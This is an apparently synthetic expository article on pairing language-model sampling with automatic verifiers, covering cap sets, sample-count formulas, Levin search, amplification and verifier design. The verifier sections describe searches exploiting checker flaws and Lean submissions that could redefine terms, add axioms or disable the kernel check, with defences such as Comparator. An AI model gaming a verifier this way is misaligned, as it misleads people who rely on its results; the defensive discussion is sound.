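# Massive Sampling Against Cheap Verifiers as a Substitute for Insight

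## The basic idea of generating candidates and checking them

Generate-and-test is a way of solving problems in which one procedure proposes candidate solutions, possibly very bad ones, and another checks each candidate and discards those that fail. The method is old, but in the 2020s researchers began using large language models to propose the candidates. These programs, which have learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text they receive, can generate millions of candidates that are often wrong but seldom complete nonsense. By combining these models with automatic checkers, researchers have obtained a few new results, mostly in mathematics and programming.

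The method works on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A computer can instantly multiply two large primes, for example, but recovering them from their product can take impractically long. The best-known class of such problems is the NP-complete problems. A computer can check a proposed answer to one of them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no comparably fast way of finding the answer exists. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its target problems as "easy to evaluate" and typically "hard to solve". On such problems, a poor generator of candidates can do as well as a good one if it has some chance of producing a solution, gets enough attempts, and is paired with a check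 that rejects every wrong answer.

### A small example worked in full

The grid of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2 has 3ⁿ points in dimension n. Three different points lie on a line when, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. Davis and Maclagan show in *The Card Game SET* that this happens exactly when the three values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3 (zero modulo 3). The game has 81 cards, one for each point of the four-dimensional grid. A cap set, or cap, is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find large ones.

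In dimension 2 the grid is a tic-tac-toe board on which a line may run off one edge and come back at the opposite one. It has nine points and twelve lines, and the largest caps have four points. The set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) is one such cap, because none of its four triples sums to (0,0). Now suppose we pick four points at random. There are 126 possible picks, and a pick fails if it contains a line. Each of the twelve lines can be combined with any of the six other points, which makes 72 bad picks. No pick is counted twice, because two different lines cover at least five points. The other 54 picks are caps, so a random pick succeeds with probability 3/7, and five random picks all fail only about 6% of the time.

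Dimension 4 looks like the same problem. The grid has 81 points, and the largest caps have 20, as Giuseppe Pellegrino proved in 1971. There are about 4.7×10¹⁸ ways to pick 20 points out of 81. Follett, Kalail and colleagues give the number of 20-point caps in *Partitions of AG(4,3) into Maximal Caps* (2013). Every such cap consists of ten pairs of points around a single "anchor" point, with each pair on a line through the anchor. Each anchor has 8,424 caps, and any of the 81 points can be the anchor, so there are 682,344 caps in total. The chance that a random pick is a cap is therefore about 1.45×10⁻¹³, or one in 6.9 trillion. The chance is so small because a 20-point set contains 1,140 triples, each with one chance in 79 of being a line, so a random pick has about 14 lines on average, and a cap must have none.

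The check hardly got harder. The program has 1,140 triples to add up, or only 190 pairs to check if it keeps a table of the third point that completes each pair's line, as Knuth does in *SETSET-ALL*. A machine that tested a million random picks a second would need about eighty days, on average, to find a 20-point cap, which is slow but possible. Sampling from a language model takes far more computation than picking at random, however, and the chance that a million random picks include a 20-point cap is about one in seven million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew roughly a million samples with FunSearch, the system that beat the previous record for caps in dimension 8. They put the search space there at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, a number with more than 760 digits, which is far too large for random picking to succeed on any machine.

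If the guesser knows one fact, the anchor structure, it can fix an anchor, which sorts the other 80 points into 40 pairs, and pick ten pairs at random. There are 847,660,528 ways to do that and 8,424 of them are caps, so about one guess in 100,600 succeeds. The guesser still guesses at random within this smaller space, but it needs about 68 million times fewer attempts. In dimension 2, every such guess succeeds, because any two of the four pairs around an anchor form a cap.

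Other kinds of knowledge help too, by different amounts. Taking every point with no 2 among its coordinates always gives a cap without any search, but in dimension 4 that cap has 16 points, four fewer than the maximum. A student poster by Lipton (2025) shows an organised search that went through 9,908 configurations before ending at a cap of size 20. Knuth used symmetry. The grid has 1,965,150,720 transformations that turn lines into lines, and under them the 1,579,500 line-free sets of four points fall into two types, so a program needs to examine only one example of each.

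The check shows that a particular 20-point set is a cap, but proving that 20 is the maximum requires showing that no set of 21 points is a cap. Pellegrino proved this. Knuth reports that David Van Brink later confirmed it by computer in 1997, with a program that ran for about a week on a 90 MHz Pentium. For dimension 7, Gijswijt (2019) leaves a question mark in his table of largest sizes and sets the missing value as a challenge. Generating and checking caps can raise the record there, which mathematicians call improving the lower bound, but repeated failure to beat a record doesn't prove that it is the maximum.

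### The terms, and a disputed one

The generator is whatever proposes candidates, which are called samples. It was a random picker above and will usually be a language model from here on. The verifier is the automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores each sample. The pass probability, p, is the chance that one sample is a correct solution to the problem. If samples are independent, it takes 1/p of them on average to get a correct one. In dimension 4, p was 1.45×10⁻¹³ for random picks and about 10⁻⁵ for random pairs around an anchor. Wrong samples that a faulty verifier accepts do not count toward p.

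Insight is harder to define, but it can be treated as whatever lets a proposer reach a solution in far fewer trials than blind guessing. This definition lets us measure insight by counting trials. By that measure, the anchor fact reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of 68 million.

One objection to this definition is that a generator that had seen a 20-point cap in its training text would produce it on the first try and so count as enormously insightful, when it had only remembered the answer. Another is that the count depends on what one treats as blind guessing. In the example, the guesser did not change, and the whole gain came from the person who told it to pick pairs. Some people also define insight differently. *Brute intelligence*, a post by the blogger benn, calls the loop of educated guessing, testing and adjusting a new form of brute force, but distinguishes it from monkeys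 at typewriters. On that view, the loop already has some intelligence, however many trials it takes. Others reserve the word "insight" for understanding why an answer is right, which a verifier does not check. The definition by trials is the least ambitious of these, but it lets two people measure the same thing and compare results.

### Checking proofs with Lean

Arithmetic is enough to check a cap, but checking a proof requires a verifier for arguments, such as Lean. Lean combines a formal language for writing theorems and their proofs with a program, called a proof assistant, that checks the proofs. Users usually write short commands that tell Lean how to proceed, and Lean expands these into elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Because the kernel is small, a mathematician has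 to trust little code, and does not have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. In 2019, for example, Sander Dahmen, Johannes Hölzl and Rob Lewis wrote out in Lean the 2016 proof by Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt that no cap in dimension n has more than about 2.756ⁿ points. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

### Amplification and the ideas around it

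Amplification means organising many calls to a model to get better answers than it gives alone. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as a route to AI systems that are both powerful and trustworthy. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) starts from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a trained network suggests moves and guides 1,600 steps of tree search before each move is played. The searched move is better than the network's first suggestion. In the general case, the weak model might answer questions, and the amplified system would use some calls to break a question into pieces and others to answer the pieces. Christiano hopes that if someone finds a way to make a model smarter while keeping its aims intact, repeating it could give a very capable system whose aims are still good. He does not think that tree search towards a simple goal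 in the real world would keep a model's aims intact.

Amplification uses a lot of compute because it calls the model many times. Distillation removes the need for those calls by training a model to give directly the answers that the amplified system produces slowly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the move its search will choose. Developers can then amplify the new model, distil the result, and repeat the process.

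HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's idealised picture of where this leads. A person receives a question and may ask copies of herself subquestions. Each copy may do the same, then returns its answer to whoever asked. Nobody can build HCH, but it describes what repeated amplification would approach if every distillation were perfect.

Whether such a tree would work well depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces done by workers who each see little of the whole. This hypothesis clearly holds for arithmetic and looking up facts, but whether it holds for research is an open empirical question. The non-profit Ought set out to gather evidence on that question.

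The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the standard difficulty for the idea that generating and checking candidates can replace insight. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of one house, x, add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The puzzle asked for n and x, given that n lies between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on down) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. Asked how, he said that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to his mind. It is hard to see which of these steps he could have handed to an assistant.

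Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, bases the worry on this case. Zhu grants that reasoning people spell out in words is good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have verified most of them, but sees no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions that generated them. A commenter adds that the people in the tree might have to work out how the intuitive reasoner functions before they could imitate it, and that this effort could grow much faster than the reasoner's own. The evidence is weak on both sides. Having no idea how to divide a step doesn't show that it can't be divided, and Ramanujan is a single, extraordinary example. But nobody has shown how to divide such a step.

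Sampling seems to avoid the problem of dividing a task into parts, because each sample is a complete attempt. The method relies on verification, which is the half that Zhu grants. In the street puzzle, the condition works out to x² = n(n+1)/2, and a program that tries all 451 values of n from 50 to 500 immediately finds n = 288 and x = 204. But the program finds only that solution, while Ramanujan's continued fraction gives all of them. To find the continued fraction by sampling, someone would have to sample formulas and have a way to verify them. The argument about amplification gets difficult because many of the questions people would want to put to an amplified system, such as whether a policy is wise, have no quick way to check an answer.

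### What a practitioner does

1. Estimate how many samples the problem needs. Counting the solutions exactly, as in dimension 4, is a luxury; normally one draws a pilot batch and counts the passes. A pilot of a thousand samples with no passes is awkward, because it fits a p of one in ten thousand about as well as a p of one in a trillion, and only the second is hopeless.

2. Build the verifier, and build it before paying for samples. For cap sets it is a few lines of code: the one that Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote returns the size of a valid cap and no score at all for an invalid set. Its speed matters as well. Where checking one candidate takes minutes, the verifier eats the budget, and their typical set-up ran 150 evaluators alongside only 15 samplers.

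3. Choose what to sample. The candidates could be sets of points, pairs around an anchor, or programs that build a cap. This choice fixes the search space, and in the worked example it made all the difference. It can also shut out the best solution, if that solution does not have the form that the practitioner assumed.

4. Choose the loop. Independent draws are simple and run in parallel. The alternative is to show the generator its best earlier candidates and ask for better ones, but that needs a graded score, meaning a verifier that tells a 17-point cap from a 12-point one. A verifier that only answers yes or no gives such a loop nothing to work with until the first success.

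5. Judge the result. The more candidates a search goes through, the likelier it is to turn up one that exploits a mistake in the verifier, so the winner deserves a second check by other means. After that come the questions about credit: whether the answer was already in print, and how far a much simpler generator would have got on the same budget.

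## Independent sampling and how many samples it needs

The simplest way to pair a generator with a verifier is to sample repeatedly from the same prompt, without showing the generator its earlier attempts, and stop when a sample passes. If each sample is correct with probability p, then n independent samples all fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one correct sample is 1−(1−p)ⁿ.

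When p is small, (1−p)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−np), so the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product np. Drawing 1/p samples gives about a 63% chance of success. A 50% chance takes about 0.7/p samples, 95% takes about 3/p (because e⁻³ is about 0.05), and 99% takes about 4.6/p.

| Samples drawn | Chance of success, p = 1/1,000 | Chance of success, p = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
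| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | practically 100% | 95% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs g to generate and v to check, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average and the expected cost is (g+v)/p. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), each attempt by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to fix a bug in real software cost $0.0072. At that price, a problem with p = 1/1,000 costs $7.20 on average, and one with p = 1/1,000,000 costs $7,200, before the cost of running the tests. A 95% chance of success requires a budget of about three times the average cost. Waiting time is easier to reduce than cost because independent attempts can run in parallel. A million one-minute attempts take almost two years on one machine and about 17 hours on a thousand.

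The formula assumes that the samples vary. Brown and colleagues used a positive temperature, which makes the model choose at random among likely continuations instead of always taking the likeliest. Without that randomness, the samples would all be much the same.

### A better generator or more samples

Since only np matters, doubling p has the same effect as doubling n. If checking is free, a generator that succeeds twice as often is worth twice the price per attempt. Costly checks favour the better generator because it needs fewer of them. Suppose a weak model costs 1 unit per sample and passes with probability p, while a strong model costs 10 units per sample and passes five times as often. With free checks, the weak model costs 1/p per success and the strong one 10/(5p), or 2/p. If each check costs 10 units, the weak model costs 11/p per success and the strong one 20/(5p), or 4/p.

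Brown and colleagues compared five attempts per problem by the DeepSeek model with single attempts by two more expensive models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports in which a model must edit the code so that the project's tests pass. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The researchers also compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal computation. The smaller model solved more problems in two sets of school mathematics questions and one set of formal proofs, but the larger one almost always solved more on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

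The best choice also depends on how samples are priced. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the same Llama samples and priced one sample from the larger model at 7.8 small-model samples on the MATH problems and 10.7 on CodeContests. With a simulated verifier, always using the strongest model did about 12 percentage points worse than the best allocation in hindsight on MATH, but only about one point worse on CodeContests. Much of the MATH loss came at budgets too small for even one large-model sample. On CodeContests with real tests, the strongest model was the best choice when per-token prices were flat or rose only with the square root of model size. Practitioners therefore have to measure p and the price on their own problems, because a rule such as "use the best model" will sometimes be wrong by a lot.

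More samples can't make up for a pass probability of practically zero. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per CodeContests problem from each of the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none solved a single problem. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Each model failed 1.4 million times across the 140 problems, so its average pass probability was very probably below about two in a million. Gemma-2B, another small model, averaged 0.02%, roughly a hundred times that limit.

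### Levin's search and the conceptual jump size

Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search is a theoretical precursor of the expected compute (g+v)/p. It covers the general case in which the candidates are computer programs, some of which never finish running. Waiting for one of those to finish would take forever, so Levin's search gives each program running time in proportion to its probability.

Ray Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a procedure that starts with a small time limit T. It runs every program j for at most T·pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability assigned to the program, and checks whether it solves the problem. If none does, it doubles T and tries again. With T at 1,000 seconds, a program of probability 1/100 gets ten seconds and one of probability 1/1,000,000 gets a millisecond. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so a whole round takes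 at most T. Solomonoff puts the total time at no more than 2t/p, where t is the time needed to test the successful program and p is its probability. The total can come closer to 4t/p if one round stops just before that program would have finished its test.

Suppose some unknown algorithm A solves the problem in time T. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, quotes a 1997 account by Ray Solomonoff, according to which Levin's search solves it in at most C·T·2ᴸ without anyone having to know A. Here L is the length in bits of the shortest description of A, and C allows for a slower machine. Theorists call the search optimal up to a constant because the factor 2ᴸ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but for an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, it is already about 10³⁰. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) concludes that brute force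 is sure to succeed given unlimited time, so the hard part is finding a solution quickly.

Solomonoff used the ratio of test time to probability as a rough estimate of search time before he met Levin. He named it the "conceptual jump size", by analogy with human problem solving. It measures how hard a problem is for a particular machine at a particular point in its training. A teacher who knows one solution can calculate the jump size in advance. The result is an upper limit, because the machine may find another solution sooner.

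Training reduces the jump by raising p. In Solomonoff's example, testing a candidate takes a microsecond and the solution has probability 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes about 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine learns enough from earlier solutions to describe new ones in half as many bits, the probability rises to its square root, 10⁻⁸, and the search takes 100 seconds. The machine still guesses and the checker is no faster, but the learned regularities reduce the number of trials by a factor of a hundred million, which counts as insight if insight is defined as a saving in trials.

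Large language models now serve as Solomonoff's learned distribution. They produce text in small units called tokens, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a correct program has 300 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 95%, the model writes that exact program about once in five million tries. Its pass probability may be far higher, since many other programs would also be correct. Solomonoff hoped for a machine of roughly this kind and took Ramanujan as an encouraging example, describing his style as imaginative inductive leaps followed by numerical checking. He suggested using the book from which Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics as training material. This reading doesn't explain where the leaps came from, but it suggests that they might be a matter of a well-trained p, which one can at least try to measure.

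### Selection measured in bits

Pass probabilities span many orders of magnitude, so their logarithms are easier to work with. Finding a solution of probability p means selecting a fraction p of the generator's output, which takes log₂(1/p) halvings, or bits. A probability of one in a thousand is about 10 bits, and one in a million is about 20. In the four-dimensional cap set example, picking 20 points at random needed 42.6 bits of selection and picking pairs around an anchor needed 16.6, so knowing about the anchor reduced the selection by 26 bits.

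Best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, can shift the generator's output by only a limited number of bits. If every possible output is ranked by score and given a position u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a single random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n falls at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the shift as the average logarithm of how much likelier best-of-n makes the outputs it returns than a single draw does. This equals ln n + (n−1) times the average of ln u, and that average is −1/n for the best of n. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n−1)/n nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

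The formula gives 8.5 bits of selection for a thousand samples and 18.5 for a million. Each further doubling of the number of samples adds about one bit, so the number needed grows exponentially with the amount of selection. In dimension 8, FunSearch faced a space of about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ sets, and singling out one particular set would take some 2,500 bits. Many sets may be good enough, so the real requirement was probably smaller, but blind sampling would still have failed. Most of the selection has to come from the generator, from the way people set up the problem, or from scores that guide later samples.

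Several papers had treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one nearly every time, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit. The formula is close to exact when repeats are rare, meaning that n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. With a pass/fail verifier, the divergence is also below this bound. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct and one draws a million samples, the result is correct 63% of the time. I calculate a divergence of less than 12 bits in that case, compared with 18.5 from the formula.

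### Many problems at once

Researchers usually test sampling on a set of problems and report coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Putting the average pass probability into 1−(1−p)ⁿ can greatly overestimate coverage, because some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average pass rate of 27% on 128 problems from MATH, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The measured pass rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

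Brown and colleagues found that coverage instead climbs slowly over several orders of magnitude, often by a similar number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples. For five problems with pass probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000, 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, one sample per problem gives an expected coverage of 2%. Ten samples give 15%, a hundred 35%, a thousand 55% and ten thousand 75%. Each problem goes from almost never solved to almost always solved over a fairly short range of n, but that range is different for each problem, so the average rises steadily.

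Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved when coverage follows a power law. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts k. Across a set of problems, −log(coverage) can shrink only as k⁻ᵇ, a power law. When coverage is near 100%, −log(coverage) is approximately the share of problems still unsolved. The power law holds if the density of pass probabilities p near zero behaves like pᵇ⁻¹, and under mild conditions only then. For example, if pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1−p)ᵏ is exactly 1/(k+1), so b is 1 and doubling the samples leaves about half as many problems unsolved. A smaller b means more very hard problems. With b = 1/3, halving the unsolved share takes about eight times as many samples.

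Schaeffer and colleagues checked both parts of the argument on the Pythia samples that Brown and colleagues had collected for 128 MATH problems. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, the average followed a power law, and the pass probabilities had the long tail near zero that the theorem requires. The power law therefore describes the mixture of problems in a test set, while the chance of solving any single problem follows the exponential formula with an unknown p.

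### What sampling achieved with older models

The measurements by Brown and colleagues are still the standard reference, although they used models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of 2026. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase that still left 93% unsolved.

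Some of the gains deserve more caution. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, where a sample counts as correct if its final answer matches. Many of those answers are short numbers, and 10,000 draws will hit some of them by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier school problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90%, but that model is much stronger, so the result may not carry over to Pythia-160M. There was no comparable gain on CodeContests, where the answer is a whole program and lucky hits are much rarer.

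Coverage also counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which sample is right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that when an imperfect scorer picks the sample, accuracy may rise far more slowly than coverage or even fall.

Newer evidence suggests that the long tail of hard problems hasn't gone away with better systems. Iyengar collected 175 systems' results on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a related set. Of these problems, 26 were solved by no system and 67 by fewer than 5% of systems. Some of these may have faulty tests rather than being hard. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results and occasionally rejected even the reference solution. Different models also tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the per-problem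 pass rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the budget between the two models added 1.6 points of success, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, is an early example of sampling with an incomplete verifier. It wrote programs for coding competitions and drew up to a million samples per problem. A competition problem usually comes with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, and AlphaCode discarded every program that failed on those. Many wrong programs still passed, and a contestant may submit only a few answers. So AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on extra inputs, whose correct outputs it didn't need to know, and grouped the programs that produced identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each of the largest groups. Correct programs should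 all produce the same outputs, while wrong ones should differ from each other, though a common mistake will also form a large group. Brown and colleagues note that AlphaCode was still improving at a million samples, and that it varied the prompts to make the samples more diverse.

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied the same approach to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A proposed final grid can't be checked without the answer. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many short programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule, and ran them on the example pairs. A program that reproduced all the examples was a good candidate, and he used its output on the new grid as the answer. He solved about half of a public set of puzzles,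 and Brown and colleagues note that his score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. His success probably came mostly from the decision to sample programs, since he could test them on the examples.

### Estimating p from a pilot run

A pilot run draws N samples, counts the C correct ones and takes C/N as the estimate of p. The relative error is about 1/√C, so 100 correct samples give p to within about 10%. Three correct samples in 1,000 suggest p = 0.3%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of success could then be anything from about 340 to 4,800, so it is sensible to budget for the higher figure.

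Brown and colleagues estimate the chance of success for a budget k no larger than the pilot with a formula that avoids a small bias. The formula is one minus the probability that k samples, drawn without replacement from the N pilot samples, include none of the C correct ones. With three correct samples in 1,000 and k = 100, it gives 27.1%, while putting C/N into the usual formula gives 26.0%. Neither the formula nor the pilot alone is much help in estimating the chance of success for budgets far beyond N.

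A pilot with no passes is much less informative. If p were 3/N, the pilot would have produced at least one pass 95% of the time, so p is probably below 3/N. That is only an upper limit, and the cost depends on how small p might be. Someone who initially thought p was equally likely to be one in ten thousand or one in a trillion should, after the earlier pilot of 1,000 samples with no passes, put the probabilities at about 48% and 52%. At the DeepSeek price, the job would cost $72 in the first case and $7.2 billion in the second.

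Results on other problems of the same kind can help. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a pilot can't measure a pass probability between 0 and 1/N, but it can show how many problems fall in that range. One can fit a distribution that puts the right share of problems there and use it to predict coverage at larger budgets. On synthetic data, this recovered the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a curve directly. Iyengar used pilots of 32 samples per problem on MATH and CodeContests to predict coverage at budgets of up to 8,192, and found that a related method did worse than the simple power-law fit, missing by 3.3 percentage points on average against 2.6. Both methods are usable, but they assume that the new problem resembles the old ones, and an unsolved research problem may not.

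The same reasoning gives a rough rule for when to stop. If the power law holds with exponent b, doubling the budget solves a fraction 1−2⁻ᵇ of the problems that are still unsolved, which is half of them when b is 1 and about a fifth when b is 1/3. In a 1984 note that Grace Solomonoff reproduces, Ray Solomonoff asked whether the chance of an improvement in the next t seconds, after t₀ seconds without one, is t/t₀. This is about right when b is 1 and t is small compared with t₀. A team that has drawn a million samples without a pass is therefore very unlikely to get one from another thousand, and should either draw another million or, usually better, look for a way to raise p.

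## Building a verifier

The sample counts above assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and nothing else. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, sometimes reject right ones, and take compute to run. They can check something slightly different from what their author wanted. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, in which the choice of verifier had a large effect on the results. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly improve the programs that have scored best, so a badly chosen score misdirects every later round.

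### What a verifier needs

A verifier should accept few wrong candidates. The cap set check accepts none, because it tests the whole definition of a cap. Matching decimals is a weaker test. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Many of the problems require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only compute as a decimal. The verifier accepts a formula that agrees with the computed value to 20 digits, or to fewer if fewer are reliable. If wrong formulas gave evenly spread values, about one in 10²⁰ would match 20 digits by chance. With a five-digit test, about one in 100,000 would match, so a million wrong samples would include around ten matches. A model that saw all 20 digits could fit a formula to them, so the prompt shows at most five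 significant figures, and a language model screens out answers with hard-coded constants. Wang and colleagues still regard a match as a high-confidence conjecture that needs a proof.

A verifier should also accept enough of the correct candidates. If it accepts only a fraction a of them, the search needs 1/(ap) samples on average instead of 1/p. Losing half the correct answers at random therefore doubles the number of samples needed, which is often tolerable. Losing every answer of an unexpected form is much worse, because more sampling doesn't help. The cap set check accepts any valid cap, however the generator found it. By contrast, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI removed two problems from another benchmark in July 2026 because their hand-written verifiers might miss correct solutions. A search that uses Lean can also miss a correct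 argument if the model fails to write it formally, often because the argument relies on standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Checking should be cheap compared with generating. The expected cost of a success is (g+v)/p, where g is the price of a sample and v the price of a check. If v is a hundredth of g, a cheaper check saves at most 1%, but if v is a hundred times g, checking accounts for nearly all of the cost. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve and moments to check, with a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. Wei adds that work done in advance can make checking easier. For example, a good set of test cases for a programming problem can be written once and used to check any number of programs.

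A verifier that scores near misses can guide a search. The size of a cap is one such score. HorizonMath's existence problems don't provide one, because an object passes only if it has all the required properties. One such object is a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s in which every two rows are perpendicular. A pass/fail verifier rejects a matrix with one non-perpendicular pair of rows just as it rejects a random matrix, whereas counting the non-perpendicular pairs would distinguish them.

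The verifier also has to test the property its author wants, not a proxy for it. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for all primes, they scored each program by its average result on many large primes. Large primes matter here because in one run AlphaEvolve slightly improved on a published construction using tricks that happened to work well for small primes.

Finally, a verifier must be hard to exploit, because a search for high scores keeps any candidate that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the verifier, even without any intent to cheat. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when they replaced a condition such as "this function is positive everywhere" with a check at a finite set of points. For example, cos(2000πx) equals 1 at x = 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on, so it would pass a test at those points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. One repair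 is to bound the slope as well. If the slope's magnitude never exceeds L and the points are a distance h apart, the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its lowest tested value.

Adamczewski and Bloom take more elaborate precautions with Lean proofs. Without them, a submission could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add the conjecture as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. They use Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, which compiles each submission in a sandbox. It requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a large collection of mathematical statements in Lean, mentions an exploitable flaw in Lean that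 its developers have since fixed.

### Comparing verifiers

The table rates eight common verifiers on these properties. The ratings are rough judgments about typical cases. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A simulator uses a simplified model of the world to predict how a design would behave. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and a language-model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade answers.

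| Verifier | Accepts wrong candidates | Rejects right ones | Time per check | Grades near misses | Tests what is wanted | Under heavy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic check of a construction | Almost never, if the code is right | Rarely | Usually under a second | Often | Yes, if the object is the goal | Strong |
| Lean's core | Almost never | Rejects anything not in formal form | Seconds to minutes | No | Only if the formal statement is right | Strong, with a tool such as Comparator |
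| Unit tests | Sometimes | Sometimes, if a test is faulty | Seconds to minutes | Partly, by tests passed | Partly | Weak where tests are few |
| Simulator | Where its model is wrong | Where its model is wrong | Seconds to days | Yes | Stand-in for the real system | Weak where its model is wrong |
| Trained reward model | Often | Often | Under a second | Yes | Stand-in for people's preferences | Weak |
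| Language-model judge | Often | Sometimes | Seconds | Roughly | Depends on the prompt | Weak |
| Human expert | Occasionally | Occasionally | Hours to weeks | Yes | Usually | Moderate, but can't check many |
| Laboratory experiment | As often as noise allows | As often as noise allows | Days to years | Often | Usually | Fairly strong, but too slow for many |

A search can fool most verifiers that are fast, graded and widely applicable. Experts are more reliable but scarce. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project whose organisers had thirty referees read 39 submitted proofs, with two or three assigned to each. The referees also judged novelty and exposition, which no proof checker does, but the organisers would need to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

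A practical compromise is to put a cheap, unreliable verifier in front of an expensive, reliable one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that did this with 700 conjectures listed as open on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI systems screened candidate solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and human experts then evaluated them.

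### How AlphaEvolve's evaluators work

AlphaEvolve's users supply their own verifier (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It is usually a Python function that takes a candidate and returns a dictionary of named scores, where higher is better. If the goal is a large graph with some property, for example, the function runs the candidate program to build a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size. Other verifiers run a whole search algorithm or train a machine-learning model.

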